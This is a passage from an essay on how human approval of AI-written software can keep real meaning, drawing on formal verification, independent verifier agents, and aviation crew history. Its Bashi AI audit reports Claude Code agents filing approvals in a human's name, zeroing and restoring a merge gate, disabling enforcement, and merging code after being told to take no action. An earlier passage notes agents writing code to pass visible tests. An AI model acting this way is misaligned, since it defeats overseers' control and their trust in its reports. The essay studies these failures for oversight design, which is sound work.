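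The proofs were useful within those limits. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files, and could make the program write data outside the memory reserved for it.

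The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Anthropic and Theorem mainly proved that programs don't crash, so the two projects should be compared with care. Not crashing means much the same thing for every library, so nobody had to work out what each one was for. The sorting program that always returns an empty list would pass, and a payment program that charged every customer twice might too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

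AI agents can prove stronger properties when somebody supplies a stronger specification. Sometimes a good one already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. When code is translated, the specification can come from the original code, since a correct translation must behave the same way. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool generated the specification automatically, and AI models then translated and proved 97% of 1,276 mathematical statements from a textbook without help. This method would carry over any mistake in the original.

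For most new software there is no standard or older version to copy, so people have to be involved. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents build proofs for part of a decompression library over 1,595 working sessions. People kept control of the specifications and approved changes to them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a similar division of labour at Google DeepMind to prove important security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that set out the specifications and describe how the processor behaves, and the proof-checking kernel can't confirm that those lines are correct.

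The difference in size is the best argument for having people review specifications instead of code and proofs. If a careful reader managed 200 lines an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, the 26,000 lines of specification would take 130 hours, or three to four working weeks. The proofs would take about 16 years. But the specifications are dense mathematics about cryptography and processors, and few people could judge them well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the CLEVER audit supports their argument.

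Customers would also need to know which property a proof covers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and doesn't treat the label as evidence that a system is correct. *SafeJIT* (2026) sets a good example. It describes software that AI agents wrote to run web programs, along with a proof that the software is safe from certain kinds of attack, and states plainly that the proof doesn't show that those programs will produce the right results.

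### Checking the builder with a second agent

Most software will probably keep relying on tests for much of its evidence. When an AI agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the tests will then pass despite the mistake. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that a separate agent check the program without access to the first agent's conversation or tests.

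A person would first approve a "verification contract", which lists what the team must demonstrate before release and what evidence will count. For a document service, the contract might require that no user can ever open another user's files through a direct link, a search or an export. It would also list open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. The checking agent, or verifier, writes tests from the requirements before it sees the code, so that the code can't influence them. It then reads the code and adds tests for weak spots. If a test fails, the verifier sends the builder an example of the failure, called a counterexample, but not the test or a suggested repair. This makes it harder for the builder to write code that passes the test without meeting the requirement.

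At the end, the person receives an assurance report. In Sion and April's example, the report confirms that users can't see one another's documents but blocks the release because a payment that timed out and was retried went through twice. It also warns that nobody has tested what happens if two servers retry the same payment at once.

Sion and April tested the checking part of this scheme on three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each service had ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the programs and wrote its own tests. Sion and April then tried those tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one small deliberate error that the basic tests given to the model would miss. They ran the experiment five times for each service and counted how many faults each set of tests caught.

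The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests from a second copy of the same model, which started with no knowledge of the builder's work, caught 95.4%. The second copy did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34. A result this lopsided would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006), but the advantage came entirely from two of the services. In the loans service, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

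The builder wrote correct code in every run, but it didn't test some of the subtler things it got right. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated request from the same user even if the user had logged out and back in. The code did this, but the builder's tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

A verifier from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests. Catalini and colleagues worry that an AI checker built like the system it checks will miss the same errors. Here a fresh start helped, but using a different model didn't. With only one pair of models tested, though, GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. Sion and April also note that earlier studies of larger tasks found agents writing code to pass the visible tests, which their own builder never did.

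The results for release decisions were less encouraging. Every program the builder produced was correct, yet an automatic rule that blocked a release whenever any test failed would have stopped 14 of the 15 programs checked by the second copy of Claude. Much of this was due to a defect in Sion and April's test software, which ran some tests incorrectly. With that defect corrected, the rule would still have blocked 8 of the 15. Many firms would soon turn off a rule that blocked about half of their good releases. Because no builder produced a bad program, the experiment couldn't measure how often the rule would have stopped one.

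### What a person would still approve

Sion and April want people to approve the contract, examine the counterexamples and use the assurance report to decide on release, all without reading the code. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, so a person might keep up even if agents wrote ten times as much code. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that developers look for sufficient reasons to rely on an agent's work instead of inspecting everything it produces. One danger is that the agent under review would influence what developers see. Using an independent verifier and keeping the contract out of the builder's control both reduce that danger.

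The human part of the scheme is still untested. The experiment gave the requirements directly to the AI verifiers and produced no contracts or reports for people to judge. Sion and April call for a study of whether such reports improve people's decisions. The agents' questions suggest why people would be needed. Verifiers that worked from the requirements alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, but none of the agents ever asked whether an administrator could read everyone's documents, which a hospital or law firm would want to settle before release.

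The certifying verifier would then no longer read code but would still be needed, because somebody must decide that the requirements are right, that the assumptions about the real world are reasonable and that the remaining risks are acceptable. Sion and April say that the builder can't be the one to approve the contract or accept a remaining risk, and they make a human accountable for both. They don't say whether that person needs a licence, or whether the person or the employer pays when the judgement is wrong.

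A company could make these decisions through a committee, with no individual answerable outside the firm. That is probably enough for a shopping website. The 737 MAX is a reason to want more than a committee where lives are at stake, because the evidence passed through people whose employer had a strong interest in the result. A personal signature would help only if the signer knew enough to question a requirement and could refuse to sign without losing their job. The 2020 law tries to protect that freedom for manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA.

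The job would also require different skills from a senior code reviewer's. A certifier for a medical system would need to know how nurses use it, and to recognise when a precise-looking requirement leaves out something important. The errors in CLEVER suggest that the certifier should have AI agents check the specification too, and focus on the choices the agents can't settle.

Some of the work would continue after release. Sion and April want failures in use to lead to new requirements, and Aleti and colleagues propose treating released code as provisional while AI agents monitor its behavior. If two servers later charged a customer twice, the assurance report would show that someone had released the payment service knowing that nobody had tested that case. This is a clearer record of who accepted which risk than ordinary code review usually leaves, and a court could use it against the person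 who approved the release as easily as against the company.

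## The view that human approval becomes a formality

The most pessimistic of the three views is that companies will keep collecting signatures after the people signing have lost control. A signed report shows who approved a release, but not whether that person understood the software or could have stopped the release.

Human approval can become a formality without anyone planning it. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every software change, and AI agents then multiply the number of changes. Most of them are fine, so the approver reads less of each one, usually without consequence. The firm keeps the requirement because its customers and auditors ask for it. Eventually the signature does little except settle who takes the blame. After enough busy weeks, an approver acting in good faith can end up in much the same position as an engineer who breaks the rules by stamping unseen plans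 for a fee.

### The hardest tasks and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why people lose control of the machines they supervise, focusing on industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including stepping in when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because the plant is already behaving strangely, but has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand every day. An operator who is out of practice tends to overshoot when moving a process to a new setting, correct too far, and may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or the corrections were clumsy.

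Operators also lose their knowledge of how a plant behaves, since people gain it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop is a later version of this concern.

Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A common remedy was to make operators write the instrument readings in a log, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", so a complete and accurate log didn't prove that anyone had thought about the readings. Even an attentive operator can't check every decision of a computer that works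 faster and weighs more factors. If the firm installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's.

The argument is weaker for code review than for an industrial plant. A reviewer can usually stop for an hour, run the program and ask a colleague, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. An obvious reply is therefore to cap the number of changes each person approves in a day and make the agents wait. But a firm could then merge only as many changes as its reviewers had time to read. Firms probably wouldn't accept that for ordinary software unless their competitors had to do the same.

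More time also doesn't make up for lost practice. Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or else train on a simulator. Reviewers could similarly write some code and diagnose some failures without AI. Bainbridge added that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

### Blame for the nearest person

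Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having had only limited control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the air meets the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. One of the junior pilots raised it instead. The stall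 warning sounded, but the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the reading valid again and brought the warning back, so the correct action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found several causes, including the frozen sensors, the crew's response, their training and the way the aircraft's systems presented information. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and nobody certifies how well the pilot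 and the software work together. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so only the pilots were left to blame.

The pilots did have some control. Elish accepts that they had enough information to respond, and the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute into the emergency. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at flying manually, which they suddenly had to do when the autopilot disconnected.

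In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. According to the trade magazine Airways, the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and said they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing of the pitot tubes and inadequate pilot training. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, finding imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's Court of Cassation and noted that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019.

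Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, so the verdict doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that blame can shift from the operators to the companies. This took 17 years, and each company was fined only €225,000, the legal maximum. The case is also an imperfect test because the pilots died, so prosecutors couldn't choose between charging them and charging the companies.

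Prosecutors did have that choice in another of Elish's cases, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software drove. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver should have been watching and could have braked, but was the only person held criminally responsible for a failure that Uber's engineers had helped cause.

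Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, software errors caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The technicians couldn't see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on inquiries and traced the fault. Many software failures also come to light slowly, which might protect whoever approved the code. A signature weakens that protection because reporters and lawyers can identify the approver from the first day.

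However, people may look harder for faults they will have to answer for, even if they still miss many. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of every 100 faulty changes, and the risk of losing a licence raises that to 40. The licence would stop ten more faults, but the reviewer would still miss 60. The extra motivation also helps only if the reviewer can act on it. Someone with three minutes per change can't check much more carefully out of fear, and the people most willing to sign on those terms may be the ones with the least to lose.

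### Policies that rely on human oversight

Governments often answer worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies for algorithms that governments use. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, and an agency may be able to comply by adding a person who accepts whatever the machine recommends. Others require officials to keep their discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone with the authority to override the algorithm.

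Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. In the 2016 Loomis case, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because the judges remained free to disregard it. Green also discusses Detroit, where human review of matches helped to justify the police's use of facial recognition software. Officers still arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match in 2020, and the police chief blamed the error on poor detective work.

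Green's findings suggest that giving overseers real power to refuse isn't enough, since a person can have the authority to override an algorithm without knowing when to use it. Commenting to the Financial Times on decisions to ban Gmail accounts, Green also pointed out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

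The power to refuse may matter more in software than in a courtroom. A judge can't test whether a defendant will reoffend, but a programmer can run the code on difficult inputs and show a manager any failure. An approver who can refuse without being sacked can also hold up a release until there is time to test it, even if they know of no fault.

Green would make the institution, more than the individual overseer, responsible for showing that oversight works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its human oversight is effective. It would test people with the algorithm beforehand, then track when they override it and with what results. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before it could adopt the algorithm. Private software has no obvious equivalent of that public approval, but a regulator or insurer could adopt the first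 stage. Before accepting certifiers' signatures, it could require a trial showing that they catch serious faults at the speed the firm expects them to work. A firm would find this requirement harder to meet with a rubber stamp than a rule requiring only a signature.

### The 71 approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers. It was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and planned to show the auditor that someone other than the author had approved every code change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the firm's technical lead, checked whether its records could support that claim. Manji works with two engineers and directed many Claude Code agents at once. Some agents wrote changes, one reviewed the engineers' work and filed approvals, and another merged the results. The agents had no accounts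 of their own and mostly worked through Manji's account on GitHub, which stores the firm's code.

Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. The study covered 786 merges between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and agents appeared to have played a part in 657 of them. From 3 October, GitHub consistently blocked changes to the main version unless an account other than the author's had approved them and a required test had passed. Not counting automatic updates to third-party components, 263 changes were merged under this rule, and in every case the exact version merged had been approved and had passed the test.

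| Whose account gave the valid approval | Who opened the change | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's only | Manji's account, normally through an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's only | Another engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's only, filed by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of AI help | 57 |
| Manji's only, filed by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

So 71 merges, or 27%, were approved only by an agent acting in Manji's name. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the version that customers use.

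In some of those 71 cases, Manji made the decision and had an agent file the approval, and in others Manji left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which cases were which, and nobody can now work it out.

The engineers' approvals didn't always mean that a person had read the code either. One engineer told Manji that AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, decided whether to approve, and read "the exact text that goes out under my name", which is weak evidence that having one's name on a review encourages care. The same engineer found a test that had passed in the automatic system but failed in three of five runs on their own machine, and the team fixed it before merging. Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme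 values.

The record could still leave out good judgement. The engineer approved two changes on condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

The agents could also get around the gate. On 29 September, before steady enforcement began, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a declared emergency, agents repeatedly switched enforcement off to merge changes. That week, 17 merges broke the firm's own rule, and four of them never received an approval. Written instructions didn't reliably stop agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes anyway. In October, another merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds on working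 copies that the gate didn't cover. Six were merged before the tests on their latest versions had started. The combined change later went through the gate properly.

Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own identities. This isn't enough on its own, because on GitHub an account that can propose changes can also submit reviews. The firm would also have to count only approvals from a list of named people, and let only people alter the gate. These steps would have made clear who filed the 71 approvals, and they look easy to take. They wouldn't ensure that anyone read the code, since a person could still click "approve" 71 times in an afternoon without reading it. Three days after the study ended, Bashi had not introduced these steps.

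The audit covers one small firm, and only two weeks of steady enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the questions, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. The transcripts came only from Manji's computer, so agents may have filed some of the engineers' approvals too. Manji also didn't compare faults in the 71 changes with faults in the rest, so the 71 may have been just as safe. The 27% figure therefore can't be applied to other firms. Bashi still shows that a firm can satisfy a two-person rule every time and be unable to prove that two people were involved. Manji had little reason to exaggerate this, because it reflects badly on Manji's own controls.

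### Telling a working sign-off from an empty one

Counting refusals isn't enough to show whether human approval is a formality. Bashi's reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of merged pull requests after the team began working under the approval rule, up from 2.7% before. A low rate could mean that the code was good or that the reviewers weren't paying attention. What happens after a refusal is more informative. An approver has real authority if a refusal delays the release and the approver keeps their job and influence.

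To find out whether approvers catch errors, a firm could plant known faults in some changes and count how many get through at the normal workload. It would need to do this sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised. For low-risk software, a firm could instead let a random sample of changes skip human approval and compare the faults that appear later. If approved changes had no fewer faults, approval would be adding little safety, even if a court could still use it to decide whom to hold liable.

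The firm should also be able to show what the approver knew. Manji suggests regularly asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to agents, although people may overstate their diligence, especially to their manager. A harder test would be to pick a change a week after its approval and ask the approver what could have gone wrong, what evidence ruled that out, and what would have made them refuse.

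## Why airliners still have licensed captains

In the 1940s, an airliner crossing an ocean could have five people working in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Today the minimum is two pilots. Machines took over most of the work of the other three, and their jobs disappeared. Airliners still have a captain, even though machines now do most of the flying too.

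### From five to two

Airlines stopped carrying radio operators, who sent messages in Morse code, once pilots could talk to controllers by voice over long distances. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position from the stars and radio signals until the 1960s and 1970s, when airlines installed inertial systems that track position by measuring the aircraft's acceleration.

Flight engineers lasted longer. They sat behind the pilots at a panel of dials, managed the engines, fuel, hydraulics, electrical power and cabin pressure, and needed a federal licence. From the late 1940s, US rules required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off, however easy the aircraft was to operate. In the mid-1960s the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that the proposed crew could manage all its tasks safely.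 The FAA approved two new jets, the Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737, for a crew of two pilots.

Unions fought over the third cockpit seat for more than twenty years. Around 1960, some American airlines flew jets with crews of four because the pilots' and flight engineers' unions couldn't agree whose members should have the third seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) later got several airlines to fly the 737 with a crew of three, although the FAA required only two. When manufacturers planned a new generation of larger two-pilot airliners, ALPA threatened to stop work nationwide. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-person task force, chaired by former FAA head John McLucas, to settle whether two pilots were enough.

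The task force could draw on some fifteen years of experience with two-pilot jets. In July 1981 it concluded that two pilots could fly the new airliners safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third person. ALPA accepted the result. Boeing had already begun building some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and converted most of them before delivery. The Australian airline Ansett kept the third seat after pressure from its unions. In 1989 the Boeing 747-400 brought two-pilot crews to the largest long-haul jets, and flight engineers gradually disappeared from passenger flights as airlines retired their older aircraft.

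A strong union could therefore keep people in the cockpit for years after the regulator had stopped requiring them, but not indefinitely if flights without them had a good safety record. The flight engineer was also easier to remove than a captain would be. Automatic warning systems took over monitoring the gauges, leaving the pilots to make any remaining judgements. The captain was already responsible for the whole flight, so nobody had to decide who would be in charge afterwards.

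### What the law asks of a captain

A captain's final authority over a flight begins before takeoff. At a US airline flying scheduled routes, the captain and a licensed dispatcher, who plans the flight and follows it from the operations centre, must both sign a release before departure. They may sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely, so the airline can't lawfully send the aircraft without the captain's agreement.

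Captains also have to keep proving their competence. A US airline captain must hold a type rating for the aircraft, and normally must have passed a proficiency check within the past year and completed either another check or a simulator course within the past six months. During the check, the captain handles emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off while an examiner watches. Once a year, a check pilot also observes the captain on an ordinary route. Many airlines instead use training programmes with different intervals, each approved individually by the FAA. Either way, captains regularly practise for failures they may never face in service, as Bainbridge recommended for people who supervise reliable machines.

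Two sets of rules keep a second pilot beside the captain. Certification rules make the manufacturer show how many people it takes to fly an aircraft type safely. Operating rules set a minimum for airlines, whatever the manufacturer has shown. That minimum is two pilots in the United States. In Europe, it is two for commercial flights in any jet, or in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

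Some small jets, including the HondaJet, are certified for one pilot. An owner can fly one alone, but a European company selling flights in the same jet needs two pilots. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, say large aircraft are treated more strictly mainly because an airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aeroplane, so more lives are at stake. A manufacturer that built an airliner one person could fly would therefore still have to persuade governments to change the operating rules.

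### One pilot awake during the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider a smaller step: letting one pilot manage long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on long flights so that the crew can rest in turns. The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for the change, which could let two pilots fly routes that now need more. They think it could eventually lead to flights with a single pilot throughout, given better systems and training.

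European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes on an ordinary flight while the other takes charge. The manufacturers' idea would extend this practice, leaving one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned a study of whether having one pilot on duty while the other rests would be as safe as having two on duty. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study and published its final reports in June 2025. The researchers surveyed pilots, ran two simulator experiments and examined how about two dozen situations, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, would change if one pilot were asleep.

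Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew flew two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. The captain left the cockpit as if to sleep, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone until something went wrong and then called the captain back. The captain returned about two minutes later but was not supposed to help until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking.

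In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal and later had a heart attack. Lisbon was an obvious place to land, but strong crosswinds had closed its airport. One pilot flying alone overlooked the closure and chose Lisbon, and the crew noticed the mistake only when the two pilots discussed the situation. One captain also chose Lisbon after returning to the cockpit, before the crew settled on Rabat.

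In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The pilots got through the checklists alone, with help from the autopilot, which kept working. One pilot accidentally switched it off and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several crew members thought the same failures would have been much harder to manage in an older, less automated aircraft.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted without waiting for the captain, and in four of those eight the crew changed the destination once the captain was back on duty. Captains told the researchers that they would always want a say in a diversion because they take full responsibility for the flight. First officers who acted alone were therefore making the captain's decision, but one said that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time". In 11 of the runs, the returning captain broke the rule by starting to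 help early. Several pilots also said they would hesitate to wake a captain without a very good reason.

The arrangement would make captains answerable for decisions made while they slept. Airlines already accept this on long flights with relief pilots, but those flights still have two pilots awake to check each other.

### Cross-checking, illness and sleep

Cross-checking bears more directly than the study's other main concerns on whether a sign-off role can catch errors. In a normal crew, one pilot flies and the other monitors, so each can notice when the other has misheard an instruction or entered a wrong number. A computer can do some predictable checks, such as whether a chosen runway is long enough, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace all of the second pilot's other checks. A lone pilot would have to check their own work, and someone who has misunderstood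 a situation is likely to misunderstand it again.

Another reason for a second pilot is that one pilot may become too ill or tired to fly. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the difference a second pilot makes, because small charter aircraft aren't airliners and accident records are likely to miss lone pilots who fell ill but recovered in time to land.

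The 1% rule, which regulators have used to set medical limits for airline pilots, gives a rough idea of how much protection the second pilot adds. A pilot who just meets the limit has a 1% chance of becoming incapacitated in the course of a year. A year has nearly 10,000 hours, so the chance in any given hour is about one in a million. The rule assumes that incapacitation is a serious danger only during the tenth of the flight nearest take-off and landing, and that a second pilot will then fail to save the aircraft one time in a hundred:

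risk of a crash per hour = 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

If nobody else on board can fly, both of the later factors disappear, because the aircraft has to land eventually. The risk rises a thousandfold, to one in a million per hour. To bring it back down, an automatic system would have to land safely in 999 of every 1,000 such emergencies. This calculation applies to flights with a single pilot throughout. If a second pilot is asleep on board, the risk depends on how quickly anyone would notice that the first was ill and how soon the second could take over.

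Pilots usually notice fairly quickly when a colleague is incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment that Zon and Roelen cite, they took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match this across the full range of problems. Eye-tracking cameras might not work well with sunglasses or changing light, and software that looks for odd control inputs has few inputs to analyze during cruise, when the pilot may do nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that could be too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

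Less dramatic problems seem to be much more common. About 6,300 pilots answered the project's survey, and 4,161 of them gave information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define "subtle incapacitation", and many cases were probably tiredness, so the figure mainly suggests that pilots often see colleagues below their best.

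A resting pilot who is woken may not be able to help immediately either. Earlier research found that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

The project's own test of sleep inertia was more reassuring. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, brought five crews to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning. This time the captain flew and the first officer slept. Two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour rest period. In the other three, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These three crews dealt with the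 fire as quickly as the other two, who had been back together for 40 minutes when theirs started. But one of the three first officers woken early didn't feel fit to act, and the captain did both pilots' tasks.

The pilots who stayed awake grew more tired and bored while alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. A rest period meant to refresh one pilot could therefore leave neither pilot fully alert.

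### Why the study isn't a verdict on every future cockpit

EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, which is a weaker claim than saying that one pilot would be dangerous. Niedermeier and Buch say that their sample is too small to estimate how often any problem would occur. Every run included a period with one pilot alone, so it's also impossible to tell how many of the poor decisions a normal crew would have made. Fischer and colleagues had planned to test ten crews twice each, but couldn't recruit enough pilots.

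Manufacturers also didn't share the details of the systems they were developing, so Zon and Roelen could only say what such systems would need to achieve. The manufacturers' aircraft might detect illness, suggest a diversion airport or brief a waking pilot better than anything the researchers could examine. But the burden of proof was on the manufacturers, and it's reasonable for a regulator not to count safety equipment it hasn't been able to assess.

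EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce these systems in cockpits that still have two pilots on duty, and to collect evidence there before anyone considers removing a pilot. The 1981 task force on flight engineers also had years of operating experience to draw on. Collecting evidence from two-pilot cockpits could take a long time, but it would answer some of the questions that testing nine crews in a simulator couldn't.

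### The Citation exemptions

American private pilots have already been flying some two-pilot jets alone. The FAA certified some models of the Cessna Citation 500 series, a family of small business jets, under its standards for small aeroplanes, which allow one pilot if the aircraft has certain equipment. It certified the others under its standards for large transport aircraft, with a minimum of two pilots. From 1984, it granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly the two-pilot models alone. It reasoned that no data showed this to be less safe, and that the exemptions would save operators money and produce useful evidence.

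In September 2026 the FAA ended its single-pilot training exemptions. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes a system in which training companies held the exemptions and endorsed pilots' logbooks, then had no further involvement in the pilots' flying. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices the exemptions didn't allow, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of 14 companies in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended, because they had broken the conditions or hadn't answered the FAA's questions.

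The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that the exempted Citations, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified for one pilot and flown by one. Both groups had a single pilot, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot would have helped. It suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft certified for two pilots, but poor training could explain much of the difference. Flying hours could also matter, because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft instead of per hour flown. If the exempted jets flew twice as many hours, the two groups had the same accident rate per hour.

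A month later, AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reported that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, had told an industry convention that single-pilot Citations flown under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. That would be more relevant evidence for a second pilot, but it isn't the comparison in the official notice, and bad training would distort it too. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an association of Citation pilots has filed freedom-of-information requests for the FAA's data.

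Two crashes show how hard the causes are to separate. In May 2025, a Citation flown by one pilot crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025, another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing seven. The person in the second seat may have been a pilot, but nobody on board was qualified to serve as the required second-in-command. Investigators hadn't determined the cause of either crash when the FAA published its notice.

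The FAA hasn't ruled out single-pilot flying in these jets. In October, Bedford said the agency would keep talking to the industry and showed interest in another route, a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. The industry wants to combine this with extra training. The safety case would then depend more on the aircraft and less on a logbook endorsement from a company that has no further contact with the pilot.

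The Citation case also shows how sign-off can fail. The rules required training, a check and an examiner's approval, but some checks were improper and some records were false. A certifying verifier's licence would be open to the same abuse if nobody inspected the people who granted it.

### Safety, law, money and unions

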